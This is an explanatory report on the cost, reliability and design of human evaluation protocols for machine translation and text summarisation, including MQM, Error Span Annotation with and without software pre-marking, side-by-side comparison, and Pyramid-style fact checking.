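Freitag and colleagues concluded that simple scores from professionals were good enough for a campaign like WMT, but that MQM was necessary for systems of similar quality. Their example in *Experts, Errors, and Context* is the Chinese–English systems from DiDi and Tencent, which were 0.04 apart in simple scores and 0.29 apart in MQM points. But MQM spreads all the systems further apart. The gap between the two was about 29% of the distance between the best and worst machine systems in simple scores and 35% in MQM, so this example is weak evidence that MQM separates close systems better.

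Developers can also use MQM to see what to fix, which is the stronger reason to pay for it. Mistranslation was the most common error in both language pairs. In English–German, machines lost more than four times as many points to it as human translators did, but the humans lost more points than the machines for adding content. eTranslation was one of the most fluent German systems but did worse on accuracy. Tohoku's system was average in fluency and the most accurate of the machines.

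Almost every automatic metric in WMT's 2020 competition agreed with the MQM ranking better than WMT's human scores did. Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 no relation. The metrics averaged 0.64 for English–German and 0.44 for Chinese–English, though these figures are uncertain, since English–German had only seven machine systems. When human translations were included in the ranking, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.16, because the metrics did not reflect how much better the human translations were. A good metric could therefore replace crowd scores for comparing machine systems with each other, but not for comparing them with human translators.

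### Where the expense arises

MQM's guidelines for researchers estimate that annotation costs about $1 per segment for three annotators, though this varies widely. At that price, annotating the 34,180 translated segments in Freitag and colleagues' study would have cost about $34,000. More recent prices can be much higher. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) estimates that having one expert annotate 10,000 segments costs about $48,920.

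Kocmi and colleagues paid annotators with MQM experience twice the hourly rate of ordinary translators. Annotators for *MQM-Chat* (2024), a version of MQM for translated conversations, earned about $18 to $22 an hour and took three to eight minutes per chat.

The work is also slow, because annotators have to find each error, decide where it begins and ends, and classify it. Kocmi and colleagues' MQM annotators took a median of 38 seconds per paragraph, or 49 seconds when each annotator's median counts equally. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that higher wages and slower work together can make an MQM segment up to ten times as expensive as a simple score. This is a rough upper figure, while Freitag and colleagues' factor of three comes from what they spent. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) estimates that ranking two translations side by side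 without marking errors would cost about a third less than MQM.

Hurrying annotators would save money, but they would find fewer errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly qualified annotators spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each segment and marked 4.66 errors per segment, while WMT's annotators spent 34 seconds and marked 0.65. The protocols differed, but the choice of annotators accounts for much of the gap, because better-qualified people working under nearly the same protocol as WMT's took about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34 errors.

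Few people can do MQM annotation, because it requires knowledge of both languages, experience as a translator and a firm grasp of more than twenty error types. The linguists who annotated biomedical texts for *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) needed at least three years of professional translation experience and a background in the field, and they took a quiz on MQM before starting. The project had only two to four annotators for each of its 11 language pairs. Google paid 11 translators to produce WMT's 2022 MQM data for English–German and Chinese–English, according to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023). Kocmi and colleagues consider MQM prohibitively expensive or impossible for languages with few professional translators.

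Wages and speed are hard to change, but the organiser can still cut costs by buying fewer judgements. Freitag and colleagues simulated smaller versions of their study to find how many judgements were needed for the ranking to reach, on average, a Kendall's tau of 0.9 with the full results. They needed 951 judgements per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. For ten systems, that means 9,510 judgements instead of 42,540 for English–German, and 37,200 instead of 60,000 for Chinese–English.

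The smaller study would need more source texts, however, because the calculation assumes one annotator per segment and only three consecutive sentences from each document. The English–German evaluation would need 317 documents, but the test set had 130. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Saldías, Foster and colleagues, 2022) found that spreading the sample evenly over documents and adjusting the result with automatic metrics reduced the average error by up to 20% for the same number of judgements.

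### How far experts disagree

Professional annotators differ widely in how harshly they mark. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese–English data, the most lenient annotator gave an average of 3.50 points per segment and the harshest gave 6.27. That gap is more than three times the 0.82 points between the best and worst machine systems. Some of it arises because annotators received different documents, and much of it cancels out in the ranking because every annotator judged all ten translations.

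Annotators also disagree with themselves. Kocmi and colleagues asked the same people to repeat their MQM annotation after two months. Only 29% of the errors overlapped with an error marked in the other round, and 12% also had the same severity and category.

Different teams can apply different standards. On the same English–German translations, the professionals who produced WMT's 2023 MQM data marked 3.37 errors per segment, while Kocmi and colleagues' experienced annotators marked 0.53. Yet the two teams put 74 of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order. An annotator who overlooks most errors can still rank systems well if the overlooked errors are spread fairly evenly across the systems.

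The marks are much less dependable than the ranking. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured how well pairs of annotators agreed in WMT's 2023 MQM data. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if every error span that one annotator marked overlaps with one of the other's, and 0 if none does. The score was 0.51 for all errors. When the severity also had to match, it was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. Agreement on segment scores was well below 0.667, a common threshold for even tentative conclusions, although Almaghout and colleagues think that threshold may be unrealistic for such a difficult task.

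The poor agreement on minor errors will matter more as translation improves. Good systems make few major errors, so the differences between their scores increasingly depend on minor errors, on which experts agree least.

### Assigning annotators so that the ranking repeats

If experts differ this much, the way an organiser divides texts among them can change the result. Riley and colleagues tested ways of doing so in their 2024 simulations. They call their measure of stability stable ranking probability. Each simulated study in turn serves as the original, and every other study with the same protocol serves as its repeat. A repeat succeeds if it preserves the direction of all the original's significant differences, even if they are not significant the second time:

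stable ranking probability = successful repeats / all repeats

Suppose study 1 finds that system A is significantly better than B, and C significantly better than D. Study 2 also finds A significantly better than B, but puts D slightly ahead of C. Study 2 fails as a repeat of study 1 because it reverses the order of C and D, and a single reversal is enough to fail. If study 1 is instead treated as the repeat, it succeeds, because it preserves the only significant difference that study 2 found. The probability of a successful repeat is therefore 1/2 for these two studies.

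If a study finds no significant differences between systems, a repeat has no findings to contradict, so a very weak protocol could look perfectly stable. This is less of a danger in Riley and colleagues' data, where some systems were far better than others. The systems' English–German scores ranged from 0.81 to 2.96 points.

Riley and colleagues had MQM annotations for 181 documents from WMT 2022, with seven annotators for English–German and six for English–Chinese. Rankings were considerably more stable when each annotator got the same number of translations from every system than when assignment was unrestricted. They recommend having one person judge every system's version of a document, which was usually better still because that person's reaction to a particular text also cancels out when the systems are compared.

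The two datasets gave contradictory results on workload. English–German rankings were more stable when all annotators did equal amounts of work, but English–Chinese rankings were more stable when a few people did most of it. The English–Chinese annotators agreed less than the English–German annotators on single documents (Kendall's tau of 0.29 against 0.40), but more over all the documents they shared (0.85 against 0.69). Any one English–Chinese annotator would therefore have produced much the same ranking after judging many documents, while dividing the documents among more people added noise. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, with clear guidelines and training to reduce the noise. The evidence either way is weak because it comes from only two datasets, which arranged their annotators differently.

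Standardising each annotator's scores, as in DA, also helped. The gain was modest when one person judged all versions of a document, and larger when assignment was unrestricted. Organisers can therefore use standardisation to partly correct the results of a badly planned study.

None of these measures requires more judgements, although giving annotators equal shares of the work can delay a project because fast annotators have to stop when they reach their limit. These measures make a ranking more repeatable but not necessarily correct, since they cannot reveal errors that all the annotators overlook.

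### A second pass over the marks

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professionals revise an existing set of error marks to find errors that had been overlooked. The annotators could delete, change or add marks. The existing marks came from the same annotator, another professional or a language model, and the annotators were not told which. The texts were WMT 2023 news translations of 247 source segments for Chinese–English and 100 for English–German.

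The table gives the outcomes as percentages of the number of original marks, with Chinese–English first and English–German second.

| Source of the first marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same annotator | 81 / 83 | 8 / 6 | 11 / 10 | 30 / 41 |
| Another annotator | 62 / 67 | 13 / 12 | 25 / 21 | 59 / 55 |
| Language model | 48 / 48 | 23 / 28 | 29 / 25 | 174 / 202 |

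Even when annotators revised their own work, they added about three or four times as many marks as they deleted, so in a first pass people overlook errors more often than they mark correct text as wrong. The language models overlooked even more errors than the professionals, who marked 2.7 times as many in their first pass.

The second pass also made annotators agree more with one another. Riley and colleagues compared marks from separate groups, so the improvement could not come from one group copying the other. When both groups' marks had gone through a second pass, agreement on a character-level F1 score rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese–English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English–German. Agreement on which of two translations was better, or whether they were equal, rose from 0.53 to 0.57 for Chinese–English and from 0.57 to 0.66 for English–German. Much disagreement remained, so a second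 pass corrects oversights but does not settle what counts as an error.

People revising marks may also trust them too much. To test this, Riley and colleagues planted false major-error marks on words that none of the original annotators had marked. The annotators revising the marks left 13% of the false ones unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. A few people were responsible for much of this. The median annotator kept 9% and 14% respectively, but one English–German annotator kept 79%. An organiser could plant a few false marks in a pilot to identify such people before relying on their revisions.

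Annotators who started from a language model's marks took 12% less time than when annotating from scratch for Chinese–English, and 2% less for English–German. Their results were also slightly closer to marks that people had already revised, with F1 gains between 0 and 0.06. Both models were of reasonable quality, and a worse one might not have helped.

A second human pass is harder to justify, because someone has to read the source and the translation again. If the purpose is to rank systems, the same money could pay for judgements of new segments, which worked better than second judgements of the same segments in Riley and colleagues' 2024 simulations. Riley and colleagues recommend revised marks for test sets that check automatic metrics, especially metrics that locate errors. If the professionals have missed an error in such a test set, a metric that correctly finds it will lose points.

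## Marking errors without classifying them

Organisers who use MQM pay annotators who know its error categories to assign one to every error. Organisers can rank systems without the categories or annotators who know them, so Kocmi and colleagues left both out of Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark errors as minor or major and then score the segment from 0 to 100. In their 2024 trial, an ESA judgement cost little more than a third as much in wages as an MQM judgement, and ESA's system ranking was as close as MQM's to a ranking by independent experts. Two later versions aim to cut the cost further, one by having software mark likely errors before the annotator starts and the other by showing the annotator several translations on one screen.

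### What ESA keeps from MQM and DA

As in MQM, annotators see a whole document and highlight each stretch of the translation that is wrong. Minor errors concern style, grammar or word choice, while major errors seriously change the meaning or make the text hard to read or use. The highlighting can be rough. If the translation omits something, the annotator highlights a label at the end of the segment. Annotators then give a score on a slider taken from DA, which has four labelled points: no meaning preserved at 0, some at 33, most at 66, and perfect meaning and grammar at 100.

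Only the slider scores count towards the ranking. MQM's penalty formula could also turn the marks into a score, but that score would be inaccurate for some segments. One system in the trial translated "entered" in "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb that means to put something in. This made the auxiliary wrong too, so the annotator marked two words. A formula would count two errors, but the annotator could treat them as one, and gave the translation 70.

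Under DA, an annotator has to find, remember and weigh the errors, and may choose a score before they finish looking. Under ESA, the annotator highlights each error they find before scoring, so the score should depend less on memory. ESA annotators still decide how much each error matters, but on average they weighed errors much as MQM does. The weights that best reproduced their scores were 4.8 for a major error and 1 for a minor one, compared with 5 and 1 in MQM.

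An annotator's slider score can also reflect an error that the annotator did not mark. To check annotators' attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". ESA annotators highlighted the nonsense in 56% of cases, but they scored the damaged version lower in 86%. For MQM the figures were 76% and 78%. ESA's marks are therefore a less complete record of errors than MQM's, which matters to a developer who wants to know what to fix.

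### ESA and MQM on the same translations

The trial used English–German translations from WMT 2023, by 12 systems and one human translator. Each contributed 207 segments, for a total of 2,691 translations. Eight bilingual annotators used ESA, and ten professionals with MQM experience used MQM. Ten translators from another agency then repeated the ESA evaluation. Kocmi and colleagues compared the rankings with the ranking from WMT's own MQM data, which a separate team of professionals had produced.

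| | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Median seconds per segment, all judgements together | 29 | 38 |
| Median seconds per segment, averaged over annotators | 34 | 49 |
| Hourly pay, relative to an ordinary translator | 1 | 2 |
| Pairs of systems in the same order as in WMT's MQM data | 74 of 78 | 74 of 78 |

Leaving out the error categories saved 23% to 31% of the time, but the lower pay for ESA annotators reduced the cost more. If wages are proportional to time, an ESA judgement cost 35% to 38% as much as an MQM judgement. An organiser who already employs MQM annotators and has to keep paying their rate would get only the saving in time.

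WMT's DA scores for the same translations agreed less well with the expert ranking. DA put the human translation in the second group, while the experts had put it clearly first. These DA scores also came from professionals, so the use of crowd workers does not explain the difference. However, the trial does not isolate the effect of marking errors, because the same people did not score the same segments with and without marking them first. Kocmi and colleagues also had no times for DA, so they could not measure how much time marking adds to plain scoring.

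The evidence on consistency is mixed. Kocmi and colleagues asked annotators to repeat their work after two months and concluded that ESA was more consistent than MQM. ESA had a higher Pearson correlation (0.40 against 0.19), which depends on the size of the differences between scores, but a lower Kendall's tau (0.15 against 0.21), which depends only on the order of the scores. All four figures are low. As with MQM, the rankings are far more dependable than the judgements they are based on.

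The two groups of ESA annotators also differed in thoroughness, with the first marking 0.45 errors per segment and the second 1.00. This difference matters less than it would under MQM's formula because the ranking depends on the slider, but an organiser still should not compare error counts from different groups of annotators.

### WMT changes to ESA

WMT replaced DA with ESA in 2024. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that annotators used ESA for nine language pairs, while another team judged the remaining two with MQM. Most annotators were translators, linguists or other experienced bilinguals, but selected paid crowd workers from Toloka judged the translations from English into Russian and Ukrainian and some of those into Spanish. The organisers again tested annotators by including 12 damaged copies in every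 batch of 100 segments, and had someone else redo any batch that failed. In the final data, 96% of the damaged copies scored lower than the originals.

The results looked like a large gain in precision. WMT ranks systems in clusters, which are groups that the evaluation cannot fully separate, so more clusters make a ranking more informative. In 2023, DA produced 37 clusters from 114 systems, with about 1,400 judgements per system. In 2024, the organisers found 59 clusters among the same number of systems, with about 750 judgements per system.

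They warn that this was not a direct comparison, because the systems, texts and annotators had all changed. The statistical test had changed too. The 2023 test treated two systems' scores as unrelated samples, while the new one compared them segment by segment, which cancels out variation in segment difficulty and usually detects more differences between systems. Some of the extra clusters also came from one language pair, English–Icelandic, where the systems differed so much in quality that almost every one had its own cluster.

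The judgements took only 22 seconds per segment on average. At that speed, the 57,000 judgements the organisers report would take about 350 hours and cost about £14,000 at the illustrative £40 an hour. But the English source segments averaged nearly 40 words, counting punctuation. Reading one of those and a translation of similar length in 22 seconds requires a speed of about 210 words a minute, and leaves no time to mark errors or choose a score.

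More careful annotators distinguished more finely between the same translations. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* compares evaluations of eight of WMT's English–Russian translations on a sample of 497 segments. WMT's ESA scores separated the translations into only two clusters, one containing seven of the eight. Annotators who met stricter language requirements, also using ESA, separated them into six clusters.

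These annotators took about two and a half minutes per segment, while WMT's organisers report 23 seconds for English–Russian. In the time each careful judgement took, WMT could have collected about six of its quick ones, which would also have made the ranking more precise. The comparison does not fully isolate the annotators' skill either, because these annotators saw all eight translations at once and WMT's saw one at a time.

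### Letting software mark the errors first

Annotators spend much of their time looking for errors. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had software search first. The program, GEMBA, gives the language model GPT-4 a source text, its translation and one worked example, and asks for a list of errors. It marks possible errors liberally, because annotators can delete a wrong mark faster than they can find an error the program missed. Annotators correct the marks and then set the slider themselves, without a suggested score.

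In the trial, 21 professional translators evaluated the same 2,691 English–German translations as before. The table compares their results with those of the first ESA group, which worked without software. An agreement of 1 means that two sets of scores rank the segments in the same order.

| | ESA | ESA with software |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
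| Seconds per marked error | 71 | 31 |
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Agreement of annotators with their own earlier scores | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The time per marked error fell by more than half, but mainly because there were over three times as many marks. Organisers pay for whole segments, and the time for those fell by only 10%. Over all 2,691 translations, that saves about four and a half hours out of 43. The figure of 71 seconds is also hard to reconcile with the others, since 58 seconds divided by 0.45 errors is about 129. (The 58 seconds come from the same work that had a median of 29, so they are presumably a mean, which a few very slow segments can raise.)

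Annotators could have saved a little more time by leaving imprecise marks alone. In 13% of cases, they moved a mark by five characters or fewer, which meant deleting it and drawing a new one. This had no effect on the ranking, which uses only the slider scores. The software made the time spent on each segment more predictable. An annotator's time on a segment differed from their own average by 32 seconds, compared with 43 under ordinary ESA.

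Skipping segments saves more time. The software found no errors in 24% of the translations. These scored 95 on average, and annotators added no errors to nearly nine out of ten of them. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced these scores with 100, as if nobody had judged the segments, only one pair of systems changed places in the ranking. Leaving out the source segments that most systems had apparently translated without error gave a similar result. If skipped segments take as long as others, skipping and pre-marking together would reduce the 43 hours to about 30. The saving is probably smaller, because segments without errors tend to take less time.

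An organiser could also use the software only to choose which segments to skip, and hide its marks from the annotators. That would keep most of the saving and leave the remaining judgements independent of the software.

Skipping will become more tempting as translations improve and software finds fewer errors in them, but also riskier, because more of the remaining errors will be ones the software cannot detect. Better software would reduce this risk. On WMT's 2023 MQM data, Almaghout and colleagues found that the recent model Qwen3.5-397B agreed with human annotators about which segments were error-free more often than the annotators agreed with one another. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so about as often as the annotators, but two other models did worse, so an organiser would need to test a model before using it to remove a quarter of the segments.

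### Whether annotators defer to the software

Annotators have a financial reason to accept the software's marks without checking them. Zouhar and colleagues found that the number of corrections stayed the same throughout, which suggests that annotators did not gradually stop checking. In the damaged translations, the damage was deliberately left out of the software's marks, but annotators still highlighted it in 71% of cases, compared with 56% when they worked without software. They also became more sceptical after seeing a damaged document, accepting 84% of the software's marks in the document before it and 73% in the document after it.

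In the same test, however, annotators with software gave the damaged version a lower score in only 76% of cases, down from 86% under ordinary ESA. The damage was also obvious nonsense, and annotators who notice that may still overlook a subtle mistranslation that the software has not marked. The test did not check whether annotators wrongly kept marks on correct text.

The higher agreement in the table doesn't settle the matter either, because two annotators who start from the same marks will agree more whether the marks are right or wrong. The stability of the ranking has the same problem, since a single judge with a fixed bias will be very stable. Zouhar and colleagues drew random subsets of the segments and counted how many pairs of systems came out in the same order as in the full data. The average was 93.9% for ordinary ESA and 95.2% with software, and they suggest that 2,000 judgements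 with software could be as useful as 2,500 without. But the software's marks with no human involved reached 95.6%.

The ranking provides direct evidence of such a bias. GPT-4, the model behind the software, was also one of the systems under test. Both the software and the annotators who used it ranked GPT-4 first, although WMT's experts had put the human translation clearly ahead of everything else. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge the bias and suggest generating the marks with two different models. They also advise against using these scores to test automatic metrics, since a metric that resembles the software would have an unfair advantage.

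This does not show that the annotators merely copied the software's marks. They changed many of them, and their scores were closer to those of WMT's experts, with a correlation of 0.29 on single segments compared with 0.24 for ordinary ESA. However, the software's own marks had a correlation of 0.42, so partly following them would also have moved the annotators closer to the experts. The loss of independence is a large drawback for a saving of six seconds per segment, at least when one of the systems being evaluated is related to the software.

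### Two translations side by side

Another way to save effort is to let annotators compare translations directly. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) tests this with three protocols. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time under ordinary MQM, marked errors in two translations side by side, or said which of two was better without marking errors. The translations were news texts from WMT 2023, and came from five pairs of systems of similar quality in each language pair. The same three annotators judged each translation under all three protocols.

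Annotators were much more consistent when they saw two translations side by side. Similar systems often make the same mistake, and an annotator should mark it in both translations. Under ordinary MQM, annotators marked the same stretch of text in both only 27% of the time for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. Side by side, they did so 68% and 79% of the time. Much of the noise in ordinary MQM therefore comes from annotators who mark an error in one system's translation and overlook it in another's. Side-by-side annotation also made annotators more consistent between systems whose translations they had not seen together, perhaps because the comparisons had taught them what to look for.

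Agreement about which translation was better rose less. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it went from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese–English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English–German. When annotators gave only a preference, without marking errors, agreement was 0.24 for both language pairs.

Preferences saved about a third compared with MQM. ESA saved a similar amount of time by leaving out categories, before counting any difference in pay, and it also provides error marks and a score. Preferences produced more ties and were worse at capturing small differences, so they suit an organiser who only needs to choose between two clearly different systems.

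Like WMT's old rankings, both forms of comparison become hard to manage when there are many systems. If annotators judge only some pairs, a system that happens to be compared with strong ones will look worse than it is.

### Several translations on one screen

Contrastive ESA (cESA) combines direct comparison with ESA's scores. Annotators see several translations of the same document in columns, mark the errors in each, and score each translation from 0 to 100. Because the scores are absolute, the organiser can average them without having to show every system's translation on the same screen.

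Zouhar and colleagues also rewrote ESA's instructions. The slider moves in steps of five points and is divided into five ranges, each with a description. A score from 65 to 80, for example, means the translation is good but needs light proofreading. Annotators can return to earlier screens and change their scores.

A small trial tested these changes by themselves, with one English–Japanese translation per screen. The annotators, who had used ESA before, took 11% longer with the new instructions (167 seconds per segment, compared with 151 with the old) but worked more thoroughly. They marked 3.5 errors per segment, up from 2.8, and two annotators' scores for the same translation differed by 13.4 points on average, down from 15.9.

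The main trial then varied the number of translations per screen. It covered 97 segments from 38 documents, translated by nine systems and a professional translator. Two of the ten translations appeared twice, to test whether annotators would score them the same both times. This made 12 versions, which divide evenly into screens of one, two, three or four. Each annotator saw a given document in only one of these layouts, so they could not carry over their scores from another layout.

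In the table, disagreement is the average difference between two scores for the same translation, in points out of 100.

| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Disagreement between annotators | Disagreement of annotators with themselves | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

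Nearly all the saving came from adding the second translation. Showing three translations per screen was fastest and had the lowest disagreement between annotators, so Zouhar and colleagues recommend it. When asked how many they could handle at once, annotators answered between two and four, and most said three or more.

The 31% saving overstates the gain for an organiser who now uses ordinary ESA, because the baseline of 77.8 seconds includes the slower instructions. If those instructions added 11% here too, ordinary ESA would have taken about 70 seconds, and three translations per screen would save about 24%. This estimate is rough because the two trials used different annotators.

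The saving also depended on the kind of text. With three translations per screen, the time per segment fell by 47% for news and 29% for narrated videos. It did not fall for social media posts, although showing two or four translations per screen did save time on them. The irregular result for posts may be due to chance, since there were so few documents, but because of it a pilot is advisable before an organiser budgets for a fixed saving.

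Some of the time saved may come from less thorough work. Annotators marked 1.5 errors per segment with three translations on the screen, down from 1.9 with one. They were also slightly less consistent with themselves, with an average difference of 10.5 points instead of 9.7, but this change is well within the margin of error.

Disagreement between annotators fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points, more than chance would explain, but this does not necessarily mean that they could tell the systems apart better, because the systems' average scores also moved closer together. The best and worst systems were 22.4 points apart with one translation per screen and 18.7 points apart with three. The range shrank by 17% and the disagreement by 15%, so annotators disagreed about as much as before relative to the differences that the evaluation had to detect. Rankings from random parts of the data matched the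 full ranking only slightly better, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.81 instead of 0.80. The main argument for showing three translations per screen is therefore that it saves time.

Translations on WMT's old ranking screens got lower marks when they appeared beside strong ones. Zouhar and colleagues tested for the same effect by comparing scores for the same translation beside stronger and weaker neighbours. A strong neighbour lowered the score by about half a point on average, though estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 points depending on the layout and how the effect was measured. Similar translations on the same screen had almost no effect on one another, and a translation's position also had almost no effect.

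Half a point is small compared with most differences between systems, but the two leading systems in this trial were only 0.6 points apart with three translations per screen. Mixing the systems at random spreads the effect across all of them, though not quite evenly, because the best system never appears beside a better one. An organiser who always showed the same systems together would distort the results much more.

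The layout may also affect the comparison between humans and machines. The human translation came fifth, 4.9 points behind the leader, when annotators saw one translation at a time, and third, 1.9 points behind, when they saw three per screen. With only 97 segments, chance could explain much of that change, but it also fits the older finding that annotators tend to miss errors in machine translations when they judge them in isolation.

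WMT (2026) has adopted cESA with three translations per screen to collect the human scores it uses to test automatic metrics. Its organisers will save the most on language pairs with many systems and long texts, where annotators would otherwise have to reread the source for each translation.

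## Checking summaries fact by fact

An annotator can compare a translation with its source sentence by sentence, because the translation should express everything in the source. A summary leaves most of its source out, so the annotator has to know the whole article and decide what matters in it. Careful readers can disagree about that without being wrong. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown point out in *The Pyramid Method* that people choose different content when they summarise the same text.

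Researchers have therefore tried replacing the overall score with a list of yes-or-no questions about whether the summary contains particular facts. Annotators agree much more on the answers than on an overall score, but people have to write the list and check every summary against it.

### Overall scores from crowds and experts

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, tested how well overall scores work for summaries. They collected 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles from CNN/DailyMail, a dataset that pairs articles with human-written bullet-point summaries. Five crowd workers and three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance (whether it selects the important content). Two of the experts had published papers on summarisation and the third had written a thesis on it.

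Agreement was 0.49 among the crowd workers and only 0.41 among the experts. The experts then re-examined ratings where two of them differed by more than two points, and this time they could see one another's scores. Their agreement rose to 0.71. Some of the rise came from correcting mistakes, but some may have come from experts moving towards the majority. Even after this second round, they disagreed most about relevance and coherence.

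Average crowd scores for summaries had almost no correlation with average expert scores. Crowd workers tended to give a summary similar marks for all four qualities. One accurate summary contained the phrase "camera camera camera", and the experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd gave it 2.8 and 3.2. The experts gave another summary full marks for every quality, and the crowd gave it between 3.4 and 3.8.

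*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compares how individual annotators in this dataset ranked the systems for relevance. The experts' rankings agree with one another much more closely than the crowd workers' do, which may be partly because the experts took a second look at one another's scores. The crowd's average scores might still have ranked the systems well.

### The Pyramid method

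In 2004, Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed the Pyramid method as an alternative to overall scores. Several people summarise the same text, and an expert divides their summaries into content units, each stating a single fact. The expert merges units that state the same fact in different words. Each unit is then weighted by the number of summaries that contain it, which serves as a measure of its importance. Usually a few facts appear in every summary and many appear in only one, so the units form a pyramid when sorted by weight.

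An annotator then checks which units a system's summary contains. Its score is:

score = total weight of the summary's units / highest total weight possible with that many units

Suppose that four people summarise a report about a flood.

| Content unit | References that contain it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A river flooded the town | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Two people died | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Rescuers evacuated 300 homes | 1, 2, 4 | 3 |
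| The mayor blamed an old dam | 1, 3 | 2 |
| The rain began on Sunday | 2 | 1 |
| Schools will stay closed | 4 | 1 |

Summary X mentions the flood, the deaths and the dam, for a total of 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. The best possible total for three units is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, so X scores 0.9. Summary Y mentions the flood, the evacuation and the dam, and also scores 0.9 despite its different content. A third summary mentions the flood, the deaths and a fact that none of the references include. That fact has no weight, so the summary scores 0.7.

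Building the pyramid takes expertise, because the annotator has to find every fact in every reference, decide where one fact ends and the next begins, and recognise the same fact in different wording. For the 2005 and 2006 Document Understanding Conferences, where researchers compared summarisation systems, experts extracted about 105 facts per topic from four references of 250 words each. Checking a summary against these facts is simpler but takes a long time. Because of the cost, organisers used the method in only a few of the conferences' comparisons.

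### A version for crowd workers

*Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (Shapira, Gabay and colleagues, 2019) simplified the method so that crowd workers could do all of it. In this version, LitePyramids, two workers read each reference and each write eight short statements of fact from it. A program removes duplicate and overlong statements, leaving about 51 per topic, and the organisers draw 32 of them at random.

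LitePyramids therefore uses a sample of facts instead of the complete list. It also omits merging facts repeated across references, which Shapira and colleagues considered too difficult for crowd workers, so the facts have no explicit weights. Important facts still tend to count for more, because a fact that appears in several references is more likely to be sampled, perhaps more than once. Five workers decide whether each statement follows from a system's summary, and the majority answer counts.

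Writing the statements cost $4.80 per topic and checking them cost $5.40 per summary, including Mechanical Turk's fees. Checking one system's summaries for 20 topics therefore cost $108. Each summary needed 160 answers at about 3.4 cents each, not much more than the 2.4 cents Graham and colleagues paid for a usable translation score, so checking is expensive mainly because it takes so many answers.

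On the 2006 data, the LitePyramids ranking of systems had a correlation of 0.69 with the original Pyramid ranking, compared with 0.40 for experts' overall scores. On half of the 2005 topics, the two were almost equal, at 0.79 and 0.77. This test favours LitePyramids a little, because LitePyramids uses the same references as the original Pyramid scores and the overall scores do not. LitePyramids scores were also more repeatable than crowdsourced overall scores. When Shapira and colleagues had eight systems checked again, the LitePyramids scores changed by 10% on average, while crowdsourced overall scores had changed by 24% in an earlier study with a similar design.

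There was little room for further savings. Using three workers per statement instead of five lowered the correlation with the original scores by 0.06 to 0.08. Adding statements helped little beyond about 32, but adding topics still helped at 20, the most the data allowed. In some topics the random draw missed important facts, so systems that included those facts got no credit for them.

Later researchers saved money by using a single reference. For CNN/DailyMail, which has one short reference per article, *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) describes extracting all the units, between ten and eleven on average, and paying crowd workers $0.15 to $0.20 per summary to check them. With one reference, researchers don't have to merge or weight units, but what counts as important depends on one writer's choices.

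### Atomic content units

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) applied this design on a much larger scale to build a dataset called RoSE. Their atomic content units are facts that need no further splitting to be clear. For example, they split a sentence about the footballer Oscar leaving a match into units such as that he is Brazilian, that he came off at half-time and that Didier Drogba replaced him. They concede that a practical definition of an atomic fact may be impossible.

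The researchers wrote all 21,800 units themselves, which took two to five minutes per reference and about 150 hours in total. Three crowd workers checked each summary in the test data, and one checked each summary in the rest. They made about 50,000 judgements of 22,000 summaries, written by 28 systems for news articles and chat conversations.

Under this division of labour, the researchers write each reference's units only once and reuse them for every system. On the CNN/DailyMail test articles, with 12 systems, even five minutes of writing per reference comes to 25 seconds per summary. Workers earned $0.15 to $0.55 for checking all of a summary's units, which allows between 45 seconds and nearly three minutes at the intended wage of $12 an hour.

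Liu and colleagues also had workers from the same pool give summaries of 100 of the articles an overall score from 1 to 5. The table compares agreement under each protocol, and its last row covers all of RoSE.

| What workers judged | What they saw besides the summary | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How good the summary seemed | Nothing | 0.35 |
| Whether it covered the key points | The article | 0.22 |
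| Whether its content matched the reference | The reference | 0.27 |
| Whether it contained each unit | The reference and its units | 0.75 |

Agreement is so much higher partly because the writer of the reference has already decided what is important, so workers no longer have to. Liu and colleagues also point out that annotators who agree are not necessarily right.

The basic score is the proportion of the reference's units that a summary contains, so a system could score 100% by copying out the whole article. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues reduce the score of any summary longer than the reference:

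adjusted score = basic score × e^((1 − summary length / reference length) / α)

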